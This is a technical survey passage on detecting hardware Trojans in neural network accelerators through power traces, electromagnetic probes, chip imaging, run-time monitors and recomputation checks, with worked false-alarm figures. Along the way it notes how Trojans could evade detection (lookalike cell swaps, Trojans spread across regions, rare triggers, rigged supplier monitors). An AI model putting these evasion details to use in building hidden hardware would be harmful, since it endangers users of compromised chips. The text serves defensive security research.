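Taking more measurements does not solve this. Suppose electrical noise makes a single trace vary by 10%. Averaging 10,000 traces from one chip reduces that to 0.1%, because random noise falls with the square root of the number of traces. But the chip's transistors are the same in every trace, so the 5% spread between chips remains, and the total spread is

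√(5² + 0.1²) ≈ 5.001%

Averaging over many chips would help if all of them had the Trojan. With a separation of 0.01, though, a tester would need about 90,000 chips for the Trojan to shift the average by three standard errors. This assumes that the tester already knows the clean average exactly and that production batches don't differ.

Jin and Sullivan tested their power-gated Trojan by having 18 clean and 18 infected chips made. The circuit generated random numbers with an array of eight shift registers, and the Trojan was a ninth register that could replace one of them. With the Trojan dormant, the power use of the infected chips completely overlapped with that of the clean chips, although the Trojan was large for the circuit. In simulations of 200 clean and 200 infected chips, measuring power at eight separate points did not help detect the Trojan either.

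With the Trojan active, 16 of the 18 infected chips differed measurably from their own dormant state. Comparing each chip with itself avoids variation between chips, but it requires the Trojan to activate. A tester who saw only one state would have trouble judging the chip from its power use, because in the simulations an infected chip with an active Trojan sometimes used less power than another with a dormant one.

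*MacLeR* (2020) studied the detailed power profile of a microprocessor as it executed instructions, and found that Trojans changed this profile much more than process variation did. The accuracy of its detector fell by less than 1% on average with process variation, and by less than 9% with both process variation and worst-case ageing. A tester might therefore do better by comparing small parts of a chip's activity than by comparing its total power.

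### Measuring one region at a time

Dividing the chip into regions is another way to increase the separation. Suppose a tester could measure power separately in 256 regions that each use the same amount. A Trojan that adds 0.05% to the whole chip's power, and lies entirely within one region, adds

256 × 0.05% = 12.8%

to that region's power. If clean regions have a spread of 3%, the separation is 12.8 ÷ 3, or about 4.3. These numbers are again only an illustration, but they show how a Trojan that is undetectable in the total could stand out locally.

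The tester also has to account for making 256 comparisons on each chip. With the limit halfway between the two averages, about 1.6% of clean regions would cross it, an average of about four per clean chip. Raising the limit to 3.5 times the spread above the clean average would reduce false alarms to about 6% of clean chips, but the tester would then find the Trojan only 78% of the time. If the Trojan were divided equally among four regions, it would add just 3.2% to each, for a separation of about 1.1.

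An accelerator seems well suited to this method because it has many near-identical processing elements. A 16-by-16 array has 256 of them, and a tester could compare each with its neighbours instead of with a golden chip. Neighbours are on the same piece of silicon, so variation that affects the whole chip cancels out, leaving only the smaller differences between nearby transistors.

The first obstacle is that the processing elements normally share a power supply, which makes them hard to measure separately. *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) describes earlier attempts to find dormant Trojans from local leakage. One measured the current at several supply connections at once, and another built an array of voltage sensors into the chip. A third calculated each gate's leakage from a model of the design, but the calculation became unreliable with realistic process variation. A tester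 could run one processing element at a time, if the accelerator allows it, but the rest of the chip would still leak current.

Dynamic power also depends on how many wires the data causes to switch. Going from 0000 to 1111 switches all four wires, while going to 0001 switches only one. A processing element that receives mostly zeros therefore uses less dynamic power than a neighbour with more varied data, and the difference could easily exceed 12.8%. During ordinary inference, the elements hold different weights, so differences in their power use would reflect the model more than the chip.

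A tester can reduce this problem by loading the same weight into every element. In one common type of systolic array, inputs travel along the rows and running totals travel down the columns. With equal weights, all the elements in a row perform the same arithmetic, each a clock cycle after the one before. Elements in different rows add to different totals, so only elements in the same row can be compared fairly. The accelerator's engineers could set up this test, but a buyer who can only send models through the vendor's compiler might not be able to.

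The comparison also works only for Trojans in the array. Zhao and colleagues put theirs in the memory controller, and the one in *Evil from Within* is in the circuit that loads weights. Neither circuit has 255 neighbours to compare it with. Even within the array, no element would stand out if an attacker put the same extra circuit in all of them, a possibility Raptis and colleagues pointed out.

### Electromagnetic probes and sensors

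A magnetic probe can measure one part of a chip even if that part has no separate power supply. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in a nearby coil. A small coil responds mainly to the circuits directly beneath it. A steady leakage current induces no voltage, so the coil can detect a dormant Trojan only if part of the Trojan keeps switching.

The size of the probe limits how small a region it can measure separately. If an accelerator measuring 10 by 10 millimetres were divided into 256 equal regions, each would be about 0.6 millimetres wide, and a probe 1.5 millimetres wide would cover several at once. Probes 0.1 millimetres wide exist, but the tester has to position them precisely, and a chip's packaging may keep them too far from the circuit.

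In *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024), Wang, Panoff and colleagues built the sensing coils into the chip itself. They used the top two metal layers of a 65-nanometre encryption chip to make a 36-by-36 grid of wires with a switch at each crossing. By opening and closing switches, they could form coils of different shapes in different places. They divided the chip into 16 overlapping sensing areas.

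The chip contained four Trojans, each making up between 1.14% and 7.57% of its 28,806 standard cells. The researchers detected all four in under 10 milliseconds, using fewer than ten traces for each. A coil above the Trojans picked up two new peaks in the frequency spectrum, while a coil in a distant corner showed hardly any change. The coils' signal-to-noise ratio was 41.0 decibels, compared with 14.3 for an external probe.

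This is good evidence that measuring locally helps, but the Trojans were active. The researchers switched each one on and compared the chip's measurements with those taken while the Trojan was inactive, so process variation had no effect on the result. Their smallest Trojan had 329 cells, and they did not test whether the coils could detect it while dormant. The sensors' switches take up 5% of the chip's area, and the designer must include them before manufacture.

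### Detecting dormant Trojans from power traces

In two studies, researchers at California State University, Long Beach, tried to find dormant Trojans from the power use of a whole chip. Both studies appeared in July 2026 and used the same public collection of traces from FPGA boards. Most of the traces come from a circuit that encrypts data with AES-128, a standard method that uses a secret key. Each trace has 2,500 samples and covers one encryption.

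In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei convert each trace into a frequency spectrum. A counter that changes in step with the clock adds a regular pattern to the current. This pattern may be invisible in the original trace, but it appears in the spectrum as narrow peaks at certain frequencies. Their program removes differences in the overall size of the signal, divides the 1,251 frequencies into 79 groups, and passes them to a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The transformer classifies the trace as clean or infected.

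The experiment covered eight Trojans that leak the encryption key, with around 10,000 traces for each state of each Trojan. On average, the program classified 89.56% of traces correctly when the Trojan was dormant and 92.31% when it was active. Accuracy for dormant Trojans ranged from 77.3% to 100%. The program scored highest on Trojans with counters that switch constantly and lowest on one that leaks the key through tiny changes in leakage current.

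These results don't show how the method would perform on an unfamiliar chip. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate model for each Trojan on labelled traces of that Trojan, then tested it on other traces from the same collection. They report that all the traces for a given Trojan came from a single FPGA, so the tests didn't include the variation between chips, which is the main problem for golden-chip testing. They also use the label "TrojanDisabled" for the clean class in their classifier but for dormant Trojans when describing the data, so it is unclear which traces they treated as clean.

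The researchers altered the test traces artificially to imitate process variation. Accuracy with the Trojan dormant fell to 88.71% with 5% variation and to 80.42% with 20%. Part of this variation only made whole traces larger or smaller, and the program's first step removes that difference in size. Real differences between chips can also change the shape of the spectrum. The added noise imitated some of these changes in shape, and it caused nearly all the loss of accuracy. Traces from a few dozen physical boards would be a much better test.

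The other study, *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, trains its main model only on clean traces. The model learns to predict the next power sample from the previous 50. It treats the samples as points on a continuous curve, X, and updates an internal state, h, as the curve changes:

h(t) = h(t₀) + ∫ f(h(s)) dX(s)

Here f is a neural network that determines how far each change in the curve moves the state. The program averages the squared prediction error over a whole trace and reports a Trojan if the average is above a limit. Choosing that limit still requires some labelled traces from infected circuits.

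The collection includes six Trojans for this study, ranging from 0.29% to 4.46% of the original circuit's area. But the researchers measured sensitivity by adding random noise to clean traces to simulate a dormant Trojan. Accuracy was 55.7% with noise at 1% of the trace's peak, 80.2% at 3% and 92.2% at 5%. They concluded that Trojans with an effect below 3% could escape detection.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a dormant Trojan. The model cannot predict noise from the previous 50 samples, so noise directly increases the error that the program measures. A Trojan that draws a small, steady extra current would shift all the samples by the same amount, and the model could probably still predict the next one. The true limit for such a Trojan may be well above 3%.

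The two studies also disagree about their shared data. According to the prediction-method paper, the traces came from two boards, to account for process variation. Even if that is right, two boards are too few to estimate how much hundreds of chips would vary.

Sarker and Dofe, in *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, also trained a model only on clean traces. Their model, an autoencoder, compresses a trace and then tries to reconstruct it, which works poorly for traces unlike those it was trained on. With 20,000 clean and 20,000 infected traces from AES-128 circuits on an FPGA, the method's accuracy was 84.3%. The Trojan was a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously once a signal inside the encryption circuit activates it. Ring oscillators use a lot of power for their size, so Trojans that use less would probably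 be harder to find.

### Testing without a reference

*Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, January 2026) proposes a test that needs neither a golden chip nor labelled examples. The test looks for anything in the chip's electromagnetic emissions that stays the same when it should vary.

One way to look for a Trojan is to record a chip's electromagnetic signal and calculate how its frequencies change over time. The signal is divided into short windows for this calculation, which is repeated with windows of different lengths. For each length, a statistical program sorts the results into clusters and finds the number of clusters that describes them best. In a clean circuit, that number should depend on the window length, because short and long windows pick up different stages of the chip's work. An always-on Trojan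 adds a constant background signal, which should make the number smaller and less dependent on window length.

The experiment used 500 traces from an AES-128 circuit, with and without one Trojan that continuously leaks the key. The clean circuit produced more clusters with short windows and fewer with long ones. The infected circuit produced about three clusters over much of the range of window lengths. Tahghigh and Salmani give no error rate and no fixed threshold for deciding that a chip has a Trojan.

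Without such a limit, the method still depends on a kind of reference. Someone with a single unknown chip would have to decide whether its cluster count was suspiciously steady, and in the experiment this was clear only by comparison with a clean circuit. An accelerator might also produce steady results without a Trojan, because it repeats the same few operations for long periods. AES-128 also repeats its operations, but each encryption ends after ten rounds.

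*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) extends this work to Trojans that wait for a trigger, and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) returns to always-on ones. Most electromagnetic methods still need golden measurements or labelled examples.

### From encryption circuits to accelerators

The table below lists what each experiment measured. None of these experiments used a neural network accelerator.

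| Study | Circuit | Trojans | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Sullivan | 36 manufactured random-number chips | One extra shift register, in 18 chips | Ranges of average power | No difference while dormant; a gap in 16 of 18 chips once active |
| Wang and colleagues | Manufactured AES-128 chip | Four, 1.14% to 7.57% of cells | Fewer than 10 for each Trojan | Found all four while active |
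| Tahghigh and Salmani | AES-128 circuit | One, always on | 500 | Visible difference, but no error rate |
| *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* | AES-128 and serial-port circuits on FPGA | Six, 0.29% to 4.46% of area | 10,000 for each state | 55.7% to 92.2% accuracy on simulated dormant Trojans |
| Senevirathne and Rezaei | AES-128 on FPGA | Eight that leak keys | About 10,000 for each state | 89.56% accuracy while dormant |
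| Sarker and Dofe | AES-128 on FPGA | One ring oscillator | 40,000 in total | 84.3% accuracy |

Detection rates for encryption circuits are likely to be too optimistic for accelerators, because the same Trojan makes up a smaller share of a larger design. The AES-128 core in the public collection uses 9,707 lookup tables, whereas the language-model accelerator that Amgain and colleagues used for their hardware estimates has about 233,000, or 24 times as many. If area means lookup tables, the smallest Trojan in the collection has about 28 of them, which is 0.29% of the encryption core but would be only 0.012% of the accelerator. Its share of the power would probably fall by a similar factor.

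Accelerators have one advantage for power measurement because they generally run their commands without branching, so traces of the same job should line up well. Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi's 2026 study applies machine learning to such traces. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) also used measurements of accelerators, taken with an on-chip voltage sensor, but to detect attacks on AI models during inference.

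To test fairly whether a method can detect dormant Trojans, researchers would need many copies of one accelerator, some with a realistic Trojan and some without. They would then have to test the method on chips it had not been trained on.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

A tester can also photograph a finished chip and compare the pictures with the layout that the designer sent to the foundry. The layout replaces the golden chip as the reference, and the tester doesn't need to activate anything.

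In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four real chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. A red team of researchers changed ten cells in each chip's layout file, so that the file no longer matched the chip. This was cheaper than making altered chips and gave the other group, the blue team, the same problem. For each chip, four of the changes made it look as if the chip had an extra logic cell where the file showed only filler, and six made it look as if one logic cell had been swapped for another.

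The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then imaged it with an electron microscope. A program matched the images to the layout and cropped out each cell. The tiny vertical connections in a cell, called vias, appear as bright dots. Vias in a place that should hold only filler suggest an added cell. The program looked for swapped cells by comparing each cell with another that had the same label.

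The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. They detected every added cell, with 21 false alarms across the four chips. The three changes they missed were all swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers expected that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning would improve the results.

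In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, analyzed these pictures again. Their program first averages up to 50 examples of each type of cell to find the exact positions of its vias. It then checks whether a suspect cell matches another type better than its labeled type. The results for swapped cells were as follows.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
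|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new program found the three missed swaps using the original pictures, so no better microscope was needed. It raised many false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip because it misclassified bright marks in the pictures as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

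The program found all 24 of these swaps, but it could miss others. The red team had chosen its changes at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared all cells that had the same width but different functions, and found five pairs with identical via patterns in the 28-nanometre library and one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. Most pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

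Sharper images of the same kind would not tell the cells in these pairs apart, because their visible vias are in the same places. Techniques that reveal the chemical treatment of the silicon might, but they are expensive to apply to a whole chip. To show the danger, the researchers designed, but did not manufacture, a processor in which swapping two 28-nanometre cells gave every program full access to protected resources.

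Designers can configure their software not to use cells that have a lookalike. If an attacker swaps in one of the banned cells, it will look different from the cell that should be there. For the 28-nanometre design, banning nine types of cell increased the area by only 0.013% and the power by only 0.022%. The ban protects only against swaps that leave such visible differences, and designers must apply it before manufacture.

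### Power tests or pictures?

Imaging can detect much smaller changes. The blue team could find one added cell among nearly 1.5 million, while the smallest Trojan that Wang and colleagues detected made up more than 1% of the chip. Imaging also works whether or not the Trojan is active. Dorschel and colleagues did not test whether power measurements could reveal their two-cell swap, but they expect such swaps to be very hard to detect that way.

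But imaging destroys the chip. If 1% of the chips in a batch contain a Trojan, a tester who takes five apart has less than a 5% chance of finding one. A power test leaves the chip intact, so the tester can check the whole batch. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend power measurement as a routine check, with imaging for products that justify the cost. They warn that power tests and functional tests give only limited assurance against a Trojan with a rare trigger.

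Imaging is also slow. It took 23 to 53 hours per chip to cover only one to two square millimetres. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, imaging a 100-square-millimetre accelerator would take about five months on one microscope. Several microscopes or a faster one would shorten this. A tester could also image only the most sensitive circuits, but would then miss a Trojan elsewhere.

Pictures of a chip can only show whether the foundry followed the layout. If a dishonest supplier or a tampered design program put the Trojan into the layout, the chip will still match the layout. Pictures of an FPGA don't show the configuration that defines the accelerator, so they would miss a Trojan hidden there. Most of the accelerator Trojans that researchers have built would pass an imaging test for one of these two reasons.

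## Can anomalies be detected while the accelerator is running?

Testing usually ends before a Trojan activates. A run-time monitor is a sensor or check that stays on while the accelerator is in use, so it is still running when the trigger arrives. The payload then activates idle circuits and changes numbers elsewhere in the chip. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao suggested that these changes might grow large enough for side-channel measurements to detect, although they thought run-time monitoring would take a lot of resources.

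A monitor can also compare a chip's new measurements with its earlier ones, which largely cancels out the manufacturing differences that hamper comparisons between chips. Electrical noise, temperature, ageing and the data being processed still affect the measurements.

Senevirathne and Rezaei argue that the only meaningful time to detect a Trojan is before it activates. Their argument is strong for the Trojans they studied, which leak encryption keys, because an alarm can't make a leaked key secret again. But a wrong answer does less harm if the system discards it in time, and many accelerator Trojans act more than once. Three of the six versions in *FINN-Tro* affect every image from the fifth onwards, so an alarm at the tenth would still prevent nearly all the damage. An alarm would be much less useful if a Trojan made a car misread one stop sign and the alarm came after the car had crossed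 the junction.

### From normal measurements to an alarm

Most monitors for accelerators measure either the supply voltage or electromagnetic emissions. On an FPGA, a designer can build a voltage sensor from ordinary configurable logic. One common type sends a clock signal down a long chain of buffers. Heavy activity lowers the supply voltage, which slows the buffers, so the signal passes fewer of them in a fixed time. The sensor records how many buffers the signal passed, and the readings from one inference form a trace.

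The owner first records traces during normal use. The recordings should cover the inputs, models and temperatures that the chip will encounter, because the monitor may flag anything else as an anomaly. The monitor detects changes from this record, so it can miss a Trojan that is active the whole time, because the Trojan's effects are already part of the record.

Next, the owner fits a detector. Some detectors learn only from normal traces. Others also learn from examples of attacks, but may do badly on attacks not among those examples.

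The detector scores each trace, and the owner chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. An owner who accepts false alarms on 1% of normal inputs would collect a fresh set of normal traces and choose the score that 1% of them exceed.

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) followed these steps on microcontrollers, using a resistor in the supply line to measure power. The aim was to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The program compares each power trace with a baseline from normal inputs and calculates how likely such a large difference would be by chance. With the threshold at one in 100,000, it detected 99.984% of the adversarial examples. It raised no false alarms in a test of 318,400 inputs, both normal and adversarial.

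Those results may not carry over to accelerators. In an early experiment, Paul and Zuzak saw a clear difference between normal and adversarial traces only after averaging 150 of each, but a monitor in use has to classify a single trace. A microcontroller also does most of its arithmetic one step at a time, so its trace is easier to interpret than an accelerator's, which mixes signals from hundreds of processing elements.

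Finally, the system has to respond to the alarm. It can discard the answer, repeat the inference, hand control to a person or a simpler backup, or shut the accelerator down. Repeating the inference on the same chip may help if a counter triggered the Trojan, because the count will have changed. If the image triggered the Trojan, it will probably do so again.

### A voltage sensor beside Nvidia's accelerator

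*UniGuard* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2024) tested a monitor on an FPGA board running a small version of Nvidia's open accelerator. A voltage sensor on the same FPGA recorded traces from 400 randomly generated networks for MNIST and from ResNet models for CIFAR-10. The traces covered normal inferences and three kinds of attack: adversarial examples, software backdoors and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries.

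They then trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, to sort traces into these four categories. They used 90% of the traces for training and 10% for testing. They appear to have split the data by trace rather than by network, so most of the networks in the test probably also appeared in the training data. The table gives the percentage of traces that the detector classified correctly.

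| Traces | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.4 | 95.1 |
| Adversarial examples | 68.6 | 88.5 |
| Software backdoors | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Model extraction | 92.0 | 70.2 |
| Total, four categories | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| Total, adversarial and extraction merged | 94.0 | 93.3 |

The paper's headline accuracy of 94.0% is for MNIST, with adversarial examples and extraction queries merged into one category, so confusing the two does not count as an error. Yan and colleagues merged them because some extraction attacks use adversarial methods to generate their queries. Merging them is reasonable for an owner who only wants an alarm, but the detector's accuracy at identifying all four categories was 87.9%.

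Yan and colleagues report a third figure, 91.0%, in the table they used to choose the detector's size. It is the test accuracy of the version they adopted, which has five recurrent layers. The same table is in their 2023 preprint, *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators*, which used only MNIST, so the 91.0% must also be for MNIST. Merging two categories explains why 94.0% is higher than 87.9%, but not why the same detector design scored 91.0% in one table and 87.9% in another. Neither version of the paper explains this difference, which may come from separate training runs or different mixes of traces.

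The sensor uses only 1,051 lookup tables and 0.079 watts, about 4% of the total power, and doesn't slow the accelerator down. However, the detector runs on a separate computer and takes 0.14 seconds per check. At 30 inferences a second, the accelerator would produce about four more answers before the detector could raise an alarm about the first one. If the computer checked one trace at a time, it could keep up with only about seven inferences a second.

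Accuracy also depends on where the sensor is. Moving it to three other positions on the FPGA reduced accuracy to between 41.0% and 48.2%. Adding some traces from the new positions to the training data raised this to 70.1%, 74.7% and 91.2%. Only the 91.2% result approaches the original accuracy, although Yan and colleagues describe the improved results in general that way.

When tested on attack methods missing from its training data, the detector correctly classified 83.1% of traces from a backdoor, but only 62.6% of those from adversarial and extraction attacks. An attacker who used up to 65,536 queries to try to disguise inputs from the detector almost never succeeded.

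None of these tests involved a hardware Trojan. All three kinds of attack work through the input or the model, so they can affect activations in many layers. Yan and colleagues found that the parts of a trace that influenced the detector were scattered throughout the computation. But a Trojan that changes one logit leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The backdoor results are more relevant to *Evil from Within*, whose Trojan makes the chip run a backdoored model. However, that Trojan's 30 replacement weights are all in the last layer, whereas doctored training data can change weights throughout a network.

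### Comparing the answer with the computation

An earlier monitor, *EMShepherd* (2023), may be better suited to Trojans in the last layer. Ding, Gongye and colleagues held an electromagnetic probe near an FPGA board running a Xilinx accelerator and trained their detector only on normal inputs. It cuts each electromagnetic trace into segments that correspond to parts of the network's layers. For each segment, a classifier predicts what kind of image the accelerator is processing.

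Most of these classifiers were right 23% to 70% of the time on a set of clothing pictures with ten classes, compared with 10% for random guessing. The program combines their guesses and checks whether the combination is normal for the class the accelerator reports. For example, it raises an alarm if the accelerator reports "trousers" but the emissions resemble those for a sandal.

The method detected an average of 94% of adversarial examples when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 10% of normal inputs. It did worst on adversarial images that the accelerator reported as shirts, detecting only 65.6% of these for one type of attack. The model itself often confuses shirts with other tops. Each check took 169 milliseconds.

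In principle, this comparison should work even if the chip causes the error. If a Trojan in the last layer makes the accelerator misclassify a dog as a cat, the emissions from the earlier layers should still resemble those for a dog and so conflict with the output. The conflict might be clearer than for an adversarial example, whose activations drift towards the wrong class as it passes through the network.

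Ding and colleagues left Trojan and backdoor attacks to future work, so this remains a prediction. The method would probably miss a Trojan that replaces the entire input image, as Odetola and colleagues' design does, because the emissions and the answer would both match the replacement. It would also miss a Trojan that leaked weights without changing answers, unless the leak disturbed the emissions.

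### Faults and unfamiliar inputs

*Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used on-chip voltage sensors for two safety problems: inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph given to a digit classifier, and hardware faults. The accelerators were built with FINN, the compiler that *FINN-Tro* attacks.

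The monitor for unfamiliar inputs reduces each trace to a simple statistic, such as its lowest reading or its sum, and compares that with a threshold. Meyers set the threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs. The MNIST monitor then wrongly accepted 13% of the photographs, 31% of the clothing pictures and 67% of the digits with distortions such as added lines. It rejected all the random-noise images.

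Meyers reports that the voltage method beat existing ones in almost every case, but for the CIFAR-10 network it did worse on two of the four sets of unfamiliar images. It wrongly accepted 78% of traffic signs, for example, whereas the best software method wrongly accepted 48%.

The detection logic needs only 60 lookup tables, but the sensors need another 2,136. Together they use nearly 24% of the system's power, mostly because the sensors run at a higher frequency than the accelerator.

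The fault monitor divides the trace into short windows and sums the readings in each. A sum above a learned threshold counts as a vote for a fault, and some windows' votes count for more than others'. Meyers trained the monitor on traces from normal operation and from networks in which 1% to 10% of the weights had flipped.

In the smallest test, the monitor needed 43 inferences, or 1.43 seconds at 30 inferences a second, to reliably detect flips in 1% of an MNIST network's weights. For a traffic-sign network, it needed 335 inferences to detect flips in 2% of the weights and could not detect flips in 1% within an acceptable time. Meyers's conference poster, *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, summarises the results as "sub-second fault detection", which is true of most of the tests but not of these.

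The monitor also detected faults that hold a neuron's output at a constant value, although its training data included none of this kind. It found them within three inferences on the traffic-sign network. This is encouraging for Trojan detection, because the Trojan built by Raptis and colleagues also fixes a neuron's output. But these faults may be easier to detect than a Trojan, because they were always present and each could corrupt many neurons, since the accelerator reuses its circuits.

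### Small payloads

Missing a small Trojan could matter much more than missing a small random fault, which usually has little effect. The 1% of flipped weights that Meyers's monitor missed reduced the traffic-sign network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The MNIST network in the fault tests has 334,336 weights, so flipping 1% of them changes about 3,300. The Trojan in *Evil from Within* replaced only 30 weights, in a different network. If the disturbance in the trace depends mainly on how many weights change, the fault results are very weak evidence about whether a Trojan of that size could be detected.

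A payload that acts only on a logit would be even harder to detect. *FINN-Tro*'s payload acts at the end of an inference, after nearly all the computation is done. Meyers's monitor for unfamiliar MNIST images relies on the lowest reading in the trace, which comes mainly from the first layer, and the CIFAR-10 monitor decides about three quarters of the way through the inference. Both would miss a change in the last layer. The fault monitor could have a window that covers the last layer. An obvious experiment would be to run it on *FINN-Tro*'s infected accelerators, since both projects use FINN on Xilinx boards.

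Larger payloads should be easier to detect. For example, Zhao and colleagues' Trojan replaces many activations with zeros, which would make far fewer wires switch in the layers that follow.

Two monitors have detected active Trojans in other kinds of chip. One is the grid of sensing coils that Wang and colleagues built into an encryption chip. The other, from *MacLeR*, measures the power use of a trusted processor that shares a supply with circuit blocks that may contain Trojans. In an early experiment, active Trojans in those blocks changed the processor's power use by 1% to 35%, depending on the instruction and the Trojan. *MacLeR* trained the monitor on some Trust-Hub Trojans and reports 96.256% accuracy on others. This is better evidence about Trojans than UniGuard or EMShepherd provides, but the monitor relies on the power profiles of individual processor instructions, so it would need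 a redesign for an accelerator.

### False alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a paper can be unworkable in use. At 30 inferences a second, a rate of 6% produces

30 × 0.06 = 1.8 false alarms a second

or about 155,000 a day. If a Trojan acted once a day, the owner would have to find one real alarm among all of those.

The next table shows the same calculation for the monitors above, assuming all inputs are normal. The UniGuard calculation uses the share of normal traces that the detector labelled as any kind of attack.

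| Monitor | False alarms per normal inference | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| EMShepherd | 10% | 10,800 |
| Meyers, unfamiliar inputs | 5% | 5,400 |
| UniGuard, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 5,292 |
| UniGuard, MNIST | 2.6% | 2,808 |
| AdvScan, at its chosen threshold | 0.001% | 1.1 |

AdvScan's false-alarm rate follows from its threshold of one in 100,000, if its statistical assumptions hold. Paul and Zuzak observed no false alarms, but their whole test was equivalent to less than three hours of operation at this speed. Only a much longer test could show that false alarms are rare enough for a product that runs all year.

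Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses weaker signals. If the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve and a Trojan shifts the score without changing its spread, detecting 95% of activations with a 6% false-alarm rate requires a shift of about 3.2 standard deviations. Detecting the same share with only one false alarm a day requires a shift about twice as large, roughly 6.6 standard deviations.

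### Combining evidence over time

A monitor can also wait for several suspicious inferences before it raises an alarm. Meyers describes an example detector that catches 95% of faulty inferences but also flags 36% of normal ones. If every flag raised an alarm, the detector would be useless, with nearly 11 false alarms a second. Requiring at least 9 flags in 11 inferences reduces the false-alarm rate to below 1% for each group of 11.

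If the errors are independent, the exact false-alarm rate is about 0.26%, and the chance of detecting a lasting fault rises to 98.5%. This is a large improvement, but at 30 inferences a second there would still be a false alarm about every two and a half minutes. A longer sequence would reduce the rate further.

The same rule does badly against a Trojan that acts intermittently. One version of *FINN-Tro* acts on every fifth image, so only two or three images in any group of 11 are affected. Even if the detector flagged 95% of those, the chance of reaching nine flags would be only about 1% to 3%. A Trojan that acted on one image in a million would have almost no effect on the number of flags, so the monitor would have to recognise a single activation to detect it.

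An owner could look for other patterns, such as a flag on every fifth inference, but would have to guess the pattern or search for many of them. Each extra search raises the chance of a false alarm.

Combining evidence also works less well when the errors are not independent. Consecutive video frames are very similar, so if a camera enters a tunnel and the monitor wrongly flags the first dark frame, it will probably flag the next ten as well, and the rule will raise a false alarm. A rise in temperature or an updated model could cause false alarms for hours. Collecting more frames does not help when the baseline no longer describes normal operation, so the owner would have to record a new one, preferably after checking that the change has a harmless cause.

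### Who built the monitor?

A monitor inside the chip may come from the same supplier as the accelerator. A dishonest supplier could design the monitor to keep reporting normal operation while the Trojan is active. Testing the monitor with deliberate faults, as Meyers did, would show that its alarm works in general, but not that it works when the Trojan's trigger is present.

Even a monitor from an honest supplier needs protection. Meyers's monitors store their thresholds in memory that software can rewrite while the chip is running. The owner can therefore adjust the thresholds without rebuilding the circuit, but an attacker with the same access could set them so high that no alarm would sound.

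The sensor can also threaten privacy. The same thesis uses on-chip voltage readings to reconstruct the images that an accelerator was processing. On MNIST, the original classifier recognised 65.75% of the reconstructed images. Yan and colleagues argue that their sensor does not create such a leak because only the defender can read it, but this holds only if the defender can trust whoever built the sensor.

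An external monitor avoids part of this problem. Ding and colleagues' probe has no electrical connection to the accelerator, and Paul and Zuzak's method needs only a resistor that the owner can add to the supply line. The owner could buy either from a company unconnected with the chip. MacLeR is only partly external. It analyses measurements outside the chip but collects them with circuits inside it, and it assumes that at least one block on the chip is trustworthy.

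External probes are expensive and awkward to use on a chip in service, which is partly why Wang and colleagues built their coils into the chip. External measurements also tend to cover more of the chip at once, so an owner who relies on them out of distrust for the supplier may have to accept a less sensitive monitor.

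## Can wrong answers be caught or limited without finding the Trojan?

If a Trojan changes an answer, anyone who knows what the answer should have been can detect the change without a sensor or a golden chip. This check can't detect a Trojan that leaks weights without changing the answers, such as the one Wu and colleagues simulated.

### Running the model again on a second device

The simplest check is to give the same model and input to a second device and compare the outputs. This would expose the Trojan in *Evil from Within* as soon as a sign with the trigger patch appeared, and the one in *FINN-Tro* as soon as its counter reached the set number. It would also expose a split attack like HAMLOCK, because the altered model gives the right answer on hardware without the Trojan. It would miss an ordinary software backdoor, since both devices would run the same backdoored model.

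Checking every answer this way needs a second accelerator of about the same speed. A cheaper option is to recompute a random sample on a slower device that the owner trusts. If the owner recomputes 1% of inferences, the chance of catching a single triggered one is 1%. The chance of catching at least one of 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. On average, 99 wrong answers get through before the first one is caught.

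Spot checks work best against Trojans that act often. At 30 inferences a second, checking 1% of answers would take about three seconds to expose a Trojan that corrupts every answer. A Trojan that acts once a day would go undetected for about 100 days, and one that makes a car misread a single stop sign would escape 99% of the time.

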